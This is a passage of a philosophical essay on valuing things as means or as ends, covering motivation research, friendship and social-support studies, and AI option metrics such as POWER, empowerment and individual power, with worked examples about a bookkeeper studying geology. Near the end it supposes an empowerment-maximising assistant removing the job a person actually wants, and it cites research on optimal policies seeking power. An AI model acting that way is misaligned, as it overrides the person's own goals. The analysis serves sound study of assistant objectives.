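We can also look for an interaction by adding a reward to something people already enjoy. A meta-analysis by Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled the results of many experiments on rewards and intrinsic motivation. Psychologists use "intrinsic motivation" for the wish to do something for its own sake, so it corresponds to valuing a thing as an end, not to intrinsic value in Korsgaard's sense. A reward may weaken that wish, as taking orders for cakes spoiled the baker's Sundays. If it does, the interaction is negative, and giving an activity a use adds less value than the use has on its own.

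The meta-analysis drew criticism, and the question is hard to settle. Suppose we pay children to draw, stop paying them, and find that they draw less than children we never paid. They may like drawing less than they did, but they may also have had enough of it for one day, or be waiting to see whether we will start paying again. The kind of reward matters too. A child who wins a prize for the best picture learns that she draws well, which may increase her pleasure in drawing, whereas a child who gets a coin for every picture learns only that an adult wants pictures. We shouldn't expect a single interaction to hold for every reward and activity. Even if the drop is real, watching a child draw for an hour after an experiment can't show us what drawing will be worth to her over her life.

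An employer or a college can't easily assign people their motives, so researchers often have to ask about them. Wrzesniewski and colleagues (2014) studied internal and instrumental motives among cadets at West Point, the American military academy. A cadet can have both kinds of motive, so we can ask whether an instrumental motive adds to an internal one or interferes with it. If cadets with both did worse than cadets with only internal motives, this would count against the view that more reasons to do something are always better.

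However, this would be an interaction between motives in their effect on a cadet's career, whereas our formula concerns the value of the career to the cadet. A woman who joins the army because she loves it and wants the free education may leave after five years, having got a great deal of both enjoyment and education. Her early departure would count as a failure if we measured success by length of service, but she might not regret joining. Cadets who report instrumental motives may also differ from the others in ways that affect their careers, such as having less money. And a motive that a cadet reports on one occasion, like the bookkeeper's answer over her loan forms, doesn't show how much the career is worth to the cadet.

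Rewards and uses need not spoil an activity. Kruglanski and colleagues (2018) propose a theory of means–ends fusion, which predicts that an activity feels like its own end when it is closely tied to one goal. A use can therefore make an activity more enjoyable if the person connects the activity closely enough with its goal. This would explain how someone can begin something as a means and come to love it. If the bookkeeper wants above all to be a geologist, studying a cliff may already feel like being a geologist, but it may feel like a chore if she only wants a better salary and geology is one of several courses that would lead to it.

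The theory is about how an activity feels, and an activity can feel like an end without being worth doing for its own sake. Someone might be absorbed in a game that she would rather not have started. But for activities that are worth enjoying, the theory implies that the number of uses matters as well as their value. Suppose the university adds a module that would also qualify the bookkeeper for office jobs in insurance, and the wider choice is worth £10,000 to her. If the course then feels less like becoming a geologist, and the value of her enjoyment falls by £15,000, she is £5,000 worse off overall despite the extra career option.

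## Friendship and benefits that depend on not being the aim

The bookkeeper's love of geology makes her course more useful to her, but the course would still get her some kind of job even if she found rocks dull. A friendship may be different, because if she cared nothing for her friend Daniel, she might lose most of his help as well as the pleasure of his company.

Aristotle says that no one would choose to live without friends, even with every other good. He distinguishes three kinds of friendship by what the friends love in each other. Some love the advantages they get, as business partners may, some love the fun they have together, and some love each other for their character. Aristotle doesn't regard the first two kinds as friendship in the full sense, because a man who loves his partner for the profits loves the profits rather than the partner. These friendships also end easily, because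 they last only as long as the profits or the fun.

Friends of the third kind wish each other well for each other's sake, and Aristotle says they are also useful and pleasant to each other. He thinks such friendships are rare because good people are rare. *The problem of loneliness and the place of teleological action in friendship* (Hildebrand, 2025) reports Kieran Setiya's objection that Aristotle's view makes friendship a reward for merit, which a friend would lose if his virtue lapsed. The bookkeeper could love Daniel for himself even if Daniel were vain and late for everything. But we can accept Setiya's objection and keep Aristotle's other claim, that friends stay useful to each other for longer when they don't seek each other out for their usefulness.

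### The dependence argument

That claim suggests an argument about any benefit people get from their friends:

1. Friends give each other lasting support largely because each values the other as an end.
2. A person who keeps friends only for their support treats them as replaceable.
3. So support is least secure for a person who makes it her aim.

The conclusion doesn't follow yet. The first premise explains the support the bookkeeper gets by how Daniel feels about her, but the second is about how she feels about him. If he adores her and never suspects that she is using him, he will keep supporting her. We need to add the premise that people tend to stop valuing friends who don't value them back. This is plausible because friends have years to notice who turns up when there is nothing to gain, although some people are charming enough to hide their motives for a long time.

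If both friends only want support, the friendship can fail without either detecting the other's motive. Suppose the bookkeeper and Daniel each give the other four evenings of help a year. Then she falls ill, needs forty evenings and can offer none in return. If Daniel only wants support, he would have to give forty evenings to restore an arrangement that brings him four a year, when a new acquaintance could offer him those four straight away. He therefore has the most reason to leave when she most needs his help. If he values her as an end, her illness doesn't weaken his reason to stay.

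### Support without affection

Daniel might also stay for other reasons. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) describes Lisa, who has come through a long depression with the help of her oldest friend, Helen. When Lisa tries to thank her, Helen sincerely replies that Lisa deserved it after all she had done for Helen, that they had agreed to stick together, and that she will probably ask the same of Lisa some day. Helen's support lasted as long as Lisa needed it, though she explains it by duty and fair return. Insurance companies also pay people in their worst years without caring about them, because a contract obliges them to. If "support" means practical help, the first premise is too strong.

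But Lisa might well find Helen's answer chilling, as Railton says. Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, gives a similar example, which philosophers have discussed ever since. You are bored and restless in hospital after a long illness when Smith comes across town to see you, as he has done before. You tell him what a good friend he is. He protests that he is only doing his duty, and as you talk you realize that he means it and would have visited anyone who needed cheering up as much as you did.

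Smith's visits are as long and as frequent as a devoted friend's, and until he explains why he comes, they probably cheer you up just as much. After that, you can no longer take them as a sign that he cares about you. Friends provide two different benefits. One is practical help, such as loans and lifts to the clinic, which a person can give from many motives. The other is the knowledge that somebody cares about you in particular, which nobody can give from duty alone. The first premise is true almost by definition of this knowledge, but only sometimes true of practical help.

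In a 1981 paper that Hildebrand quotes, Stocker went further and argued that a person who acts for the sake of a friendship, such as to preserve it, isn't acting for the sake of the friend. Hildebrand thinks this asks too much of ordinary friends. He describes someone who doesn't feel moved to visit a sick friend but goes anyway for the sake of the friendship, expecting his concern to come back. Most patients would forgive him if he admitted this. Like Smith, he lacks the right feelings at the time, but he has a reason Smith lacks, one that applies to this patient and not to the stranger in the next bed.

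According to Hildebrand, we should judge a friendship by people's feelings, goals and dispositions over a long period. This seems right, and it changes how we should understand the first premise. Affection comes and goes, so support that lasts for years must continue through some weeks of little affection. Loyalty or a promise may keep a friend coming in those weeks. But a person usually becomes loyal to a friend because he values her, so loyalty doesn't make the premise false.

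### Whether useful friends are replaceable

The second premise draws on Neera Badhwar's distinction between loving a friend as an end and loving him as a means. She makes it in *Friends as ends in themselves* (Badhwar, 1987) and develops it in *Why It Is Wrong to Be Always Guided by the Best* (Kapur, 1991), which she published as Neera Badhwar Kapur. She says we love a friend as an end for his character and his particular way of seeing himself and other people. No one else has these, so no one can replace him. If we love him as a means, we can replace him with someone who serves our purpose more efficiently, and we can drop him once he has served it.

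This is close to the substitute test. If the bookkeeper wants only support from Daniel, she has no reason to refuse equal support from someone else. But she may not be able to find it. Daniel knows her history, gets on with her mother and remembers what helped the last time she was ill, and a new friend would need years to match this. Similarly, a patient may depend on a doctor who has treated her for two decades, yet have no wish for the doctor's company. So even a purely selfish person can have a good reason to keep an old friend. That reason disappears if the friend becomes less useful, for example because he falls ill.

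The word "only" in the second premise also matters. In a friendship that is an end, Badhwar allows friends to be useful to each other and to notice it, as long as a person doesn't love the friend "solely, or even primarily" as a means to something else. Hildebrand's example is someone who moves to a new city and goes to social events to make friends. That goal gradually moves to the back of his mind as he gets to know people. Hildebrand adds that need and love are hard to separate, and that needing people can make us notice what they are worth. For example, his parents' importance to him becomes clear when he thinks about how often they have looked after him.

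For most people, then, friendship is a mixed goal, and the second premise doesn't apply to them. The argument applies to someone who wants only support from friendship. To extend it to everyone who hopes to benefit from friendship, we would have to show that wanting the benefit at all tends to make people less likely to get it.

### States that we cannot reach by trying

*States that are essentially by-products* (Elster, 1981) discusses psychological and social states that can come about only as by-products of actions people take for other ends. Trying to bring about such a state prevents it. Acting naturally is one example. Railton describes a self-conscious man who behaves awkwardly at parties if he keeps wondering how he should act, so he can't become natural by watching himself.

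Elster separates these states from the much larger group that can arise as by-products but can also come about in other ways. Practical help from friends belongs to the larger group. The bookkeeper can ask Daniel for a loan, and he may well give it to her. She can also set out to make friends by joining a choir.

Her own concern for Daniel is a better candidate. She can decide to take a vitamin because it would be good for her, but she can't decide in the same way to care about Daniel for his own sake. She could still make such concern likely, for example by asking about his work and listening to the answer. According to Hildebrand, Setiya advises lonely people to attend to the other person rather than to the friendship they hope for, and thinks that listening may be enough to form a connection. Hildebrand points out that this is advice on how to make friends, so people who follow it still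 have that goal. It seems a person can aim at friendship if she doesn't think about her aim all the time. Similarly, people who have trouble sleeping can go to bed early and darken the room, but they can't fall asleep by concentrating on it.

### Keeping the benefit as a check

Railton explains how someone could want a benefit without acting for it. His example is a competitive tennis player whose obsession with winning stops him from playing his best. A professional tells him that he would win more by caring more about the game itself and less about how well he is doing. He works at this and comes to enjoy being absorbed in play. His tennis improves, and he would have given this up if it hadn't. He now plays more for the sake of playing, and he doesn't have to hide from himself that he also wants to win.

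Railton thinks we can do the same with friendship. A man who realizes that his instrumental attitude is spoiling his friendships might try to focus on his friends as such, deliberately at first and more naturally later. If he becomes happier, he continues. Railton says that such a person often acts for his friends' sake and not for his own happiness, but meets the counterfactual condition that he would not act as he does if it were incompatible with leading the happiest life available to him.

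Railton argues that a person can value a friend as an end even if he would give up the friend under some conditions. Otherwise nobody could be committed to both a spouse and a child, because one of them has to give way if their needs conflict. To be committed to someone as an end is, in part, to have reasons to act for him that don't depend on any further aim, and how strong those reasons are is a separate question. Railton adds that the deeper satisfactions come from commitments we don't keep reassessing, so a sensible hedonist would not recalculate every time another arrangement looked slightly better.

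Badhwar accepts that a consequentialist, who judges acts by how much overall good they produce, could combine his outlook with friendship in practice, but she argues that the two are *logically* inconsistent. If a friendship stopped serving the overall good, he would have to think he had no moral reason to hesitate before sacrificing it. Part of her reasoning also applies to people who aim at their own happiness. A friend is part of my happiness, Badhwar says, but I might have been happier on the whole without him, and I value him all the same.

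Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, also think that Railton misidentifies the source of the problem. They argue that kinds of relationship differ partly in their governing conditions, roughly the terms on which a person would continue or end the relationship. A condition remains one of those terms even if the person keeps it out of their everyday motives.

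But the terms could be of two kinds. Suppose Daniel adds 70 units to the bookkeeper's happiness, and someone she has just met would add 75 but take up all the time she now gives Daniel. She might have a floor, and end the friendship only if Daniel became cruel to her and the happiness he added fell below 20. Or she might compare him with the best alternative, in which case she would already have a reason to leave him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on friendship calls such a switch "trading up".

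A floor seems compatible with friendship, since few people think a friend must put up with everything. A comparison makes Daniel replaceable, which is Badhwar's objection. Railton's condition sounds like a comparison because he states it in terms of the happiest life available. But some of his examples sound more like a floor, such as the spouse who would consider leaving if the marriage proved over time to be inconsistent with his happiness.

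Railton can reply that a woman who was ready to leave a friend for 5 more units would never have had a friendship worth 70. To have the happiest life available, she would have to become someone who turns down such offers. Railton similarly says that people who aim at the general good have reason to develop commitments strong enough that they will sometimes keep them even when they know they are giving up a gain. This reply preserves the friendship, but only if she stops applying the check in the cases where it would lead her to leave for a gain. Railton leaves open whether commitments that depend on a person's own happiness can be part of the happiest lives. He also accepts that the happiest people may be those who would knowingly choose a less happy life for the sake of other values.

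So the bookkeeper can check what friendship does for her, as long as she does so rarely and doesn't use what she finds to rank her friends against other people. The third step of the dependence argument should then be that support is least secure for a person who keeps reviewing her friendships by the support they bring. It is much more secure for someone who merely wants support and would be sorry to lose it.

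### What psychologists and epidemiologists have measured

The psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills drew a distinction that resembles the one in the dependence argument. In a communal relationship, people help each other because one of them needs it. In an exchange relationship, they help in return for a benefit or because they expect one. In an experiment the two published in 1979, male students helped a woman with a task, and she thanked all of them but gave only some of them something in return. Some of the men had heard that she was single and keen to meet people, and others that she was married. The men who thought she was single liked her less if she repaid them, while those who thought she was married liked her more if she did.

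In a later study, Clark had pairs of people search a grid for sequences of numbers and share a reward. The second person in each pair could use a pen of the same color as the first person's or a different one. Strangers tended to pick a different color, which showed who had found what, but friends did this much less often.

These studies support the premise we had to add, that people respond to signs of how others regard them, but they don't show how long anyone's support would last. The men had only just met the woman, and liking someone at the end of an experiment doesn't mean they would sit with her through an illness. Friends who share a pen may also expect everything to even out over the years, in which case they would be more relaxed about exchange but still care about it.

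Crocker and Canevello (2008) studied motive more directly, following students through their first semester at college. Students who wanted to support other people reported receiving more support as the months passed, but this was less true if they were also anxious to make a good impression. This is what we would expect if the dependence argument were right. But wanting to impress people isn't the same as wanting their support, and students who are good company may find it easier both to be generous and to make friends.

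The benefits could be large. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues (2010) pooled 148 studies that followed 308,849 people for an average of seven and a half years, and found that people with stronger social relationships had 50% greater odds of surviving. If 80 out of every 100 poorly connected people survive a period, their odds are four to one. Raising those odds by 50%, to six to one, would mean that about 86 out of every 100 well-connected people survive it.

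Later reviews looked at the lack of relationships. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues (2015) combined 70 studies with about 3.4 million participants and found that the likelihood of death was 29% higher among socially isolated people, 26% higher among lonely people and 32% higher among people who lived alone. Wang and colleagues (2023) combined 90 studies of about 2.2 million people and found that the risk of death was 32% higher among socially isolated people and 14% higher among lonely people.

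Illness may cause people to see less of their friends, so these figures probably reflect some causation in the other direction, though many of the studies adjusted for people's health at the start. Even if the whole difference is a benefit of relationships, we can't infer from it why people kept them. The studies recorded things like marriage, living arrangements, network size and how supported people felt, so a man who plays golf every week with people he privately regards as sales leads would count as well connected.

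In the 2010 review, the association was strongest in studies that combined several measures of how widely people were involved with others, where more involved people had 91% higher odds of survival. A wide circle of acquaintances could raise a person's score on such measures, so the benefit may not require close friendship. Some experimental evidence also suggests that support can help without friendship. Smith and colleagues (2021) pooled randomized trials of psychosocial support for patients and found about 20% greater odds of survival among those who received it. The benefit came mainly from programs that encouraged healthy behavior, which a paid stranger can do.

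To test the dependence argument properly, researchers would have to find out why people keep their friends and then see who still helps them when they have nothing to give back. They would also have to measure practical help separately from the knowledge that somebody cares, because the argument is much more convincing for that knowledge than for practical help.

### Commitments that close options

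Friendship raises another difficulty, which would remain even if everyone's motives were perfect. A person who would drop her friends for any better offer isn't much of a friend, so friendship requires her to turn down some better offers. For Badhwar, loving a friend as an end means believing that other people's greater needs don't simply outweigh the friend's value. Hildebrand quotes an account in which the test of loyalty is whether someone sticks with the other person when that requires sacrifice.

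Suppose that in the bookkeeper's second year, the university offers her a summer of fieldwork in Iceland that would greatly improve her job prospects. Daniel is about to start chemotherapy and has no family nearby. If she stays with him, she loses the fieldwork and perhaps some of the jobs it could have led to. The commitment would have limited her even if Daniel had been well, because he might have needed her to stay. Railton is right that commitments can have limits, and Daniel may well tell her to go. But she would not be committed to him at all if his illness could never be a reason to turn down such an offer.

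What made the geology course worth doing for its own sake also tended to make it more useful. This is only partly true of friendship. The bookkeeper's commitment to Daniel is part of what makes the friendship worth having for its own sake, and it probably makes him more willing to help her, but it also takes up her evenings and restricts where she can live. His help may not make up for the choices she loses, and she could still reasonably think the friendship worth having.

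Suppose she has a contact list instead of Daniel. One person on it would lend her money, another has a spare room, a third can introduce her to an employer, and several would happily go for a Sunday walk. None of them expects more than an occasional favor. Together they offer the same help as Daniel, and she could go to Iceland without letting anybody down. If we counted only what she can do, the list would rank above Daniel. Most people would still refuse to exchange a good friend for it, and would feel sorry for someone who had nothing else.

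The dependence argument gives some reason to doubt that such a list could exist. The people on it would help her in an ordinary year, but they would have little reason to give her forty evenings when she was ill. With enough money, she could add insurance and a private nurse, and the practical help might then match Daniel's, but she would still have nobody who came to see her because they cared about her in particular.

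## What an option metric records about a goal

Option metrics count what a person can do, as we did when we ranked the contact list above Daniel. Researchers have proposed several, which count different things. Whether any of them could separate the bookkeeper's means from her ends depends on what its formula includes.

### A formula with a place for both

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, researchers describe the world as a set of states, such as "second year of the course" or "working as a surveyor". A reward function R gives each state a number for how good it is to be in that state. The value V of a state also depends on what is likely to follow it, and the Bellman equation combines the two:

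V(s) = R(s) + γE[V(s′)]

Here s is the present state, s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If R represents what a person values for its own sake, R(s) is the final part of the state's value and γE[V(s′)] is the instrumental part.

Suppose the bookkeeper's last year of study is worth 10 units to her in itself and leads to a job worth 50, and γ is 0.9. The total value of that year is 10 + 0.9 × 50, or 55 units, of which 10 are final and 45 instrumental. A colleague who finds rocks dull might take the same course for the same job. If her last year of study is worth −10 units to her in itself, its total value is −10 + 45, or 35 units.

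With this equation, nobody has to sort states into means and ends. A year with no reward of its own is a pure means, a rewarding state with nothing after it is a pure end, and many states are both. The instrumental part of one year also includes the final part of the next, since in her second year the bookkeeper can look forward to the fieldwork of the third as well as to the job. (The equation does assume that the two parts add up, which may not be true of the geology course.)

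Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, build a measure of power from the same materials. They take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and treat each reward function as a goal. Their measure, which they call POWER, is:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\* is the state's value to an agent that acts as well as possible, and E is now the average over many possible reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result on the scale of a single step's reward. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because an agent has no control over the state it is already in, so a reward for being there is no evidence of its power.

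That is a good reason, but R(s) is also the final part of the state's value. In the last year of the course, subtracting it leaves both the bookkeeper and her colleague with 45 units. In the second year their results still differ, at 49.5 and 31.5 units, because one of them looks forward to the third year and the other dreads it. Averaging over reward functions then removes this difference too. If half of the possible reward functions give a year of study 10 and the other half give it −10, the average is zero, and both women get the same result.

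After averaging over rewards, an option metric mostly records the number of options. Suppose we draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2, while an agent that can settle in either of two states can expect 2/3, because it can take the better of two draws.

Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on which reward functions we average over. If we consider only a reward function that rewards a dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. So we could tell the two women apart by using each woman's own reward function instead of an average, but we would already have to know what she values.

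A theorem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a larger role to rewards received along the way. It concerns an agent that has to act before its reward function is settled, and whose best policy trades off average reward against POWER. Enjoyment now counts, but again only as an average, so some people's love of studying and others' hatred of it can cancel out.

### Empowerment

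Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to explain what Klyubin and colleagues wanted to measure in 2005, which was how well prepared an agent is when it has no particular task. They wanted one formula that would apply equally to money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and sugar around a bacterium. Empowerment is:

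empowerment(s) = max MI(A; S), where MI(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is a sequence of actions, and S is the state a fixed number of steps later. H(S) is our uncertainty about that state, measured in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty left once we know which actions the agent took. The difference, called mutual information, is how much knowing the actions reduces our uncertainty about the state. "Max" means that we choose the action sequence at random, using the probabilities that make this difference largest. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel, where the actions are the input and the later state is the output.

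Suppose the bookkeeper has finished her course and can get any one of eight jobs by applying for it. If she picks at random, we are 3 bits uncertain about where she will end up, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to identify one job out of eight. Once we know where she applied, no uncertainty remains, so her empowerment is 3 bits. If an agency instead ignores her application half the time and assigns her one of the eight jobs at random, her empowerment falls to about 0.78 bits, although she can still end up in any of them.

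Empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead we look. At the start of a three-year course that leads to eight jobs, her empowerment is 3 bits over four steps. Over three steps, it is zero if she can't drop out, because she will be in her third year whatever she does.

The random choices serve only to compute the score. Du and colleagues note that these choices never generate anyone's behavior, and Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment measures an agent's potential to change its future, whether or not it does so. The bookkeeper would still score 3 bits for the eight jobs even if she had wanted to be a surveyor since childhood.

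### Effective empowerment

The formula for the variant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which uses actual behavior, is:

effective empowerment = E[Σ γᵗ MI(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)]

At each time t, aₜ is the person's action and sₜ is her state. The future state s⁺ is her state a random number of steps later, usually few but sometimes many. The mutual information measures how much we can learn about that future state from her present action. The formula adds this up over time, discounting later steps by γ.

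We can estimate effective empowerment by watching what a person does, without working out everything she could have done. It also leaves out options the person never uses. If the bookkeeper never paints, a shop that sells a thousand colors of paint may add a great deal to her empowerment but nothing to her effective empowerment.

### Individual power

Neither of these formulas mentions goals. Heitzig and Potham think this is a defect in a measure of power, so they start from a set of possible goals and consider how well a person could attain each of them if she pursued it. A goal is a set of states in which she would have what she wanted. Her capability C for a goal g is:

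- 1, if she is already in one of the states that satisfy g
- 0, if everything is over and she has not attained g
- γE[C(s′)] otherwise, where s′ is the next state

This is a Bellman equation whose recursion stops when she attains the goal. C is therefore the chance that she will attain it, discounted for delay. If she is sure to get a job in two steps and γ is 0.9, her capability for that job is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

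Heitzig and Potham justify the formula with six axioms. Capability must depend only on how probable each course of events is. It must be zero only if she has no chance of attaining the goal, and reach 1 only when she has attained it. It must depend on her capabilities in the states that might come next, and rise continuously as those capabilities rise. If two situations share a possible next state with the same probability, that state must not affect which situation ranks higher. More than one formula satisfies these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

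Individual power combines her capabilities for all the goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C^ζ

To calculate a person's individual power in bits, we raise each of her capabilities to the power ζ, add the results, and take the base-2 logarithm. If she can be sure of achieving whichever one of k goals she chooses, her power is log₂ k. For example, it is 3 bits if the goals are eight different jobs. The formula is based on seven axioms.

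| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| **Neutrality** | Power depends only on how many goals she can attain to each degree, not on which goals they are |
| **Increase** | Power rises continuously with each capability |
| **Independence** | A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which one ranks higher |
| **Unreachable goals** | Adding a goal she has no chance of attaining changes nothing |
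| **Reliability** | Making a likelier goal likelier still, at the expense of a less likely one, increases power |
| **Delay** | Delaying every goal equally doesn't change how situations rank |
| **Composition** | Powers over unrelated matters add up |

The first four axioms require us to apply the same function to each capability and add the results. Reliability and delay imply that this function is a power with an exponent ζ greater than 1. Composition then requires us to take the logarithm of the sum. For example, someone who can choose freely among eight jobs and independently among four flats has 32 combinations, and log₂ 32 is 5 bits, the sum of 3 bits for the jobs and 2 for the flats.

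The size of ζ determines how heavily certainty counts. If ζ is 2, a job she is certain to get adds 1 to the sum, while two jobs that she has a 50% chance of getting add 0.25 each. Heitzig and Potham favor 2 partly for its symmetry. Someone who can choose among eight outcomes has 3 bits of power, and with ζ at 2, someone who gets one of the eight by pure chance has −3 bits.

Capability also depends on a model of how people with a given goal behave, including the mistakes they make. If people are more likely to choose wrongly from a longer list, adding options can reduce their power. In one simple model, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably a person picks what she wants. With β and ζ both at 2, the best number is about six, so eight job offers would be slightly too many.

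Individual power therefore depends on whether people who pursue a goal attain it, which empowerment does not measure. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that an assistant maximizing empowerment can give people broad influence over things that matter to none of their possible goals, even when it could instead have helped them attain every one of those goals.

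They also examine how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens to her. Suppose an electrician miswires a lift so that every button takes people to the wrong floor, but no two buttons lead to the same floor. An observer who knows the wiring can still tell which floor a passenger wanted from where she gets out. The observer learns as much as before, although no passenger who trusts the buttons gets where she wants to go. A passenger's individual power would fall, because her chance of reaching each floor when she wants it would be zero.

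### Why the score cannot tell people's ends apart

Individual power thus takes goals into account, but only as a list of things somebody might want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that knows the list and holds no belief about which goal on it the person actually has. This suggests an argument that applies to option metrics in general:

1. The score depends only on which outcomes a person can reach, how surely and how soon.
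2. Two people can be able to reach the same outcomes, equally surely and equally soon, and still value different things for their own sake.
3. So two people can have the same score and different ends, and nobody can work out from the score which of them has which ends.

The bookkeeper and her colleague are such a pair if they have the same savings, abilities and chances of finding work. The course would take each of them three years and lead to the same eight jobs, but one loves the fieldwork and the other hates it.

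Even if our description of the world includes people's feelings, the metric may still assign the bookkeeper and her colleague the same power. The bookkeeper can reach the state of enjoying a geology course, which her colleague can't, but the colleague can reach the state of being miserable on one, which the bookkeeper can't. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to some possible goal, so misery on a geology course also counts as something a person might want. The two women's lists then contain different goals but may contain the same numbers, and if they do, the two have the same power by the Neutrality axiom.

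Neutrality is an explicit statement of what the argument needs, and it affects comparisons between one person's possible situations as well as comparisons between people. Suppose the bookkeeper could be certain of a job in surveying and have no chance of one in insurance, or the reverse. In both cases one capability is 1 and the other is 0, so her power is the same, although one case would delight her and the other would dismay her.

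The axiom also affects how we should compare Daniel with the contact list. Individual power can include having a friend who cares about her in particular, because someone might well have that goal. Suppose Daniel and the list would each provide the same four favors, and she can have only one of Daniel's friendship and the freedom to spend the summer in Iceland. Either way, she can attain five goals, because the friendship and Iceland each count as one. If all five are certain and immediate, her power is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

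A better objection is that what people love affects what they can achieve. If the colleague is so bored that she has only a two-thirds chance of finishing the course, her capability for each job falls by a third. With ζ at 2, this lowers her individual power by about 1.17 bits, so her boredom does affect the metric. But the score would fall by the same amount if she loved geology and had a one-third chance of running out of money. We can learn from the lower score that she is less likely to get the jobs, but we would need other evidence to find out why.

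### The course in numbers

Suppose the bookkeeper and her colleague can each study for three years and then choose among eight jobs, take a one-year online certificate that leads to the same eight jobs, or choose immediately among four jobs that require no training. Each step takes a year, γ is 0.9 and ζ is 2, and they are certain to get any job they aim for.

After the three-year course, each job is four steps away, so the capability for it is 0.9⁴, or 0.656. Squaring this gives 0.430, so the eight jobs sum to 3.44, and log₂ 3.44 is 1.78 bits. After the certificate, the jobs are within two steps, so the sum is 8 × 0.81², or 5.25, whose logarithm is 2.39 bits. The four immediate jobs give 4 × 0.9², or 3.24, whose logarithm is 1.70 bits.

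These scores count only jobs as goals. Heitzig and Potham also suggest treating every state as a possible goal, so that designers don't have to decide what people might want. We then add 1 for the starting state, where the person already is, and a term for each year of study. The three years add 0.81, 0.66 and 0.53, which brings the total for the course to 6.44 (2.69 bits). The total is 7.06 (2.82 bits) for the certificate and 4.24 (2.08 bits) for the immediate jobs.

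For comparison, we can use the Bellman equation to work out what each route is worth to each woman. As before, a year on the course is worth 10 to the bookkeeper and −10 to her colleague, and the best of the eight jobs is worth 50 to either. We also assume that neither woman enjoys or dislikes the certificate, and that the best of the four immediate jobs is worth 40.

| Route | Power, jobs only (bits) | Power, every state (bits) | Value to the bookkeeper | Value to her colleague |
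|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three-year course, then eight jobs** | 1.78 | 2.69 | 57.2 | 8.4 |
| **One-year certificate, then the same jobs** | 2.39 | 2.82 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| **Four jobs at once** | 1.70 | 2.08 | 36.0 | 36.0 |

The course is the best route for the bookkeeper and the worst for her colleague. It ranks second for both on individual power, behind the certificate and ahead of no training. An assistant that followed these scores would recommend the certificate to both women, which is good advice for the colleague but poor advice for the bookkeeper.

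Counting every state as a goal, including each year of study, helps the course a little. The course then has to lead to 10 jobs to score higher than the certificate, instead of the 13 it needs when only jobs count. This version of the metric treats the course as both a means and a possible end, because each year of study has its own term and also leads to the jobs. But that term is the same whether the student is happy or miserable.

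The choice of goals can matter more than this. If the designers listed "a job in geology" as a single goal instead of eight, and kept the four immediate jobs separate, the course would score −1.22 bits and the certificate −0.61. The four immediate jobs would still score 1.70 but would now rank first. Heitzig and Potham warn that some goals come in many more variations than others. Making every state a goal removes the need for a separate list, but the scores then depend on how finely the designers divide the world into states.

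All of these are scores at the starting state. The full objective that Heitzig and Potham propose for an assistant also takes account of the power people will have later:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

P is the combined power of everyone affected at time t, and γᵣ is the assistant's discount for later times. The settings η and ρ control how heavily the objective penalizes periods and possible futures in which people have little power. A third setting, ξ, controls how heavily it penalizes some people having less power than others. With only one person, P is ξ times her individual power.

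If we set η, ρ and ξ to 1 and γᵣ to 0.9, and count every state as a goal, L is −0.10 for the certificate, −0.18 for the immediate jobs and −0.21 for the course. The course now comes last because the objective adds a penalty for every period and the course has more periods. If we draw rewards at random between 0 and 1 and let the jobs last forever, POWER gives the same order: 0.85 for the certificate, 0.80 for the immediate jobs and 0.78 for the course.

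Whether the course ranks second or last matters little, because that depends on the settings and on where the model stops. If the model continued through each woman's career, the order might change again. But whatever we choose, the order would be the same for the bookkeeper and her colleague, as long as we use the same model and settings for both.

### Traces of ends in behavior

The argument seems not to apply to effective empowerment, which depends on how people actually behave as well as on what they can reach. Myers and colleagues say it empowers a person to reach the states she desires, not all states. If the bookkeeper spends her weekends on cliffs and her colleague in the garden, they may get different scores in the same surroundings.

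Behavior gives some evidence of people's ends, but effective empowerment can fall as that evidence gets stronger. When the bookkeeper chooses among the eight jobs, the mutual information between her choice and her future can't be greater than our uncertainty about what she will choose. If she is equally likely to pick any of the jobs, her choice can contribute at most 3 bits. If she picks surveying 90% of the time and each of the others equally often, the limit is about 0.75 bits. If she is certain to pick surveying, her choice contributes nothing.

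The more settled she is on one job, the less the choice adds to her score. If the surveying job disappeared and she chose at random among the other seven, the choice's contribution would rise from zero to 2.81 bits. An assistant that considered only this choice would therefore have a reason to remove the job she wants.

This assumes a single person with fixed tastes. In their theoretical work, Myers and colleagues instead suppose that the person's reward function comes from a range of possibilities, which could represent either our uncertainty about her or a population of people with different goals. We then can't predict the choice, because we don't know which reward function the person has. This avoids the odd result, but the score no longer describes the bookkeeper in particular.

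Even a score that did describe her in particular might not reveal her ends, because people can do the same things for different reasons. The colleague might do everything the bookkeeper does, from taking the geology course and doing all the fieldwork to becoming a surveyor, but do it because she needs the salary. If they behave alike in every state, they have the same effective empowerment. The first step of the argument then has to change so that the score depends on both what people can reach and what they do. With that change, the conclusion holds for any two people who also behave alike, a smaller group that still includes many students and employees.

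### Neutrality as a choice

The designers' reply that they never meant to score ends applies here too, since a metric isn't defective for leaving out something it wasn't designed to measure. On this view, Neutrality is a safeguard, since an assistant that gave more weight to some goals would be favoring the people who have them.

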